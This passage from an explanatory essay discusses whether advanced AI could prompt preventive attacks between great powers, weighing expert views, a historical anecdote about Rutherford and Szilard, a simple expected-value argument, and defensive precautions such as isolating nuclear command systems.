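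A preventive attack could be sabotage, a cyberattack on a data centre or the assassination of researchers rather than an invasion, and the attacker might hope that nobody could prove who was responsible. Mueller thinks open war between great powers will remain the easiest kind of conflict to deter because the losses would be so obvious. He also points out that China might not want to stop American research, since it could let American companies pay for the discoveries, then copy them and try to put them to better use.

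Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI will do for it. This is difficult because AI companies have reason to promise investors a great deal and governments cannot easily contradict them. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger is greatest while nobody knows how close anyone is, so faster and more open progress might be safer. But Brundage thinks speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety.

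Dismissing a real danger can also do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and less than 12 years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A government that wrongly concluded that AI could never threaten its nuclear forces might not discover its mistake until too late to disperse or hide them.

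A small chance of being dominated is a poor reason to start a war. Suppose a rival's AI has a 5% chance of proving decisive, and a preventive attack has a 50% chance of stopping it. The attack would then have only a 2.5% chance of preventing domination, so it would make sense only if domination were more than 40 times as bad as the war. Some people think a permanent dictatorship would be that bad. However, an attack could also fail and drive the rival to work faster in secret, and a war between nuclear powers might be as bad as the domination it was meant to prevent.

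Cheaper precautions include isolating nuclear command systems, protecting hospitals and power grids, and learning to trace cyberattacks. All of these would help if AI proved decisive, and most would be worth having even if it didn't. Mueller notes that such defensive measures give a rival little reason to feel threatened. Building more missiles or planning to sabotage the rival's data centres would also prepare a country for the worst, but could convince the rival that an attack was coming.
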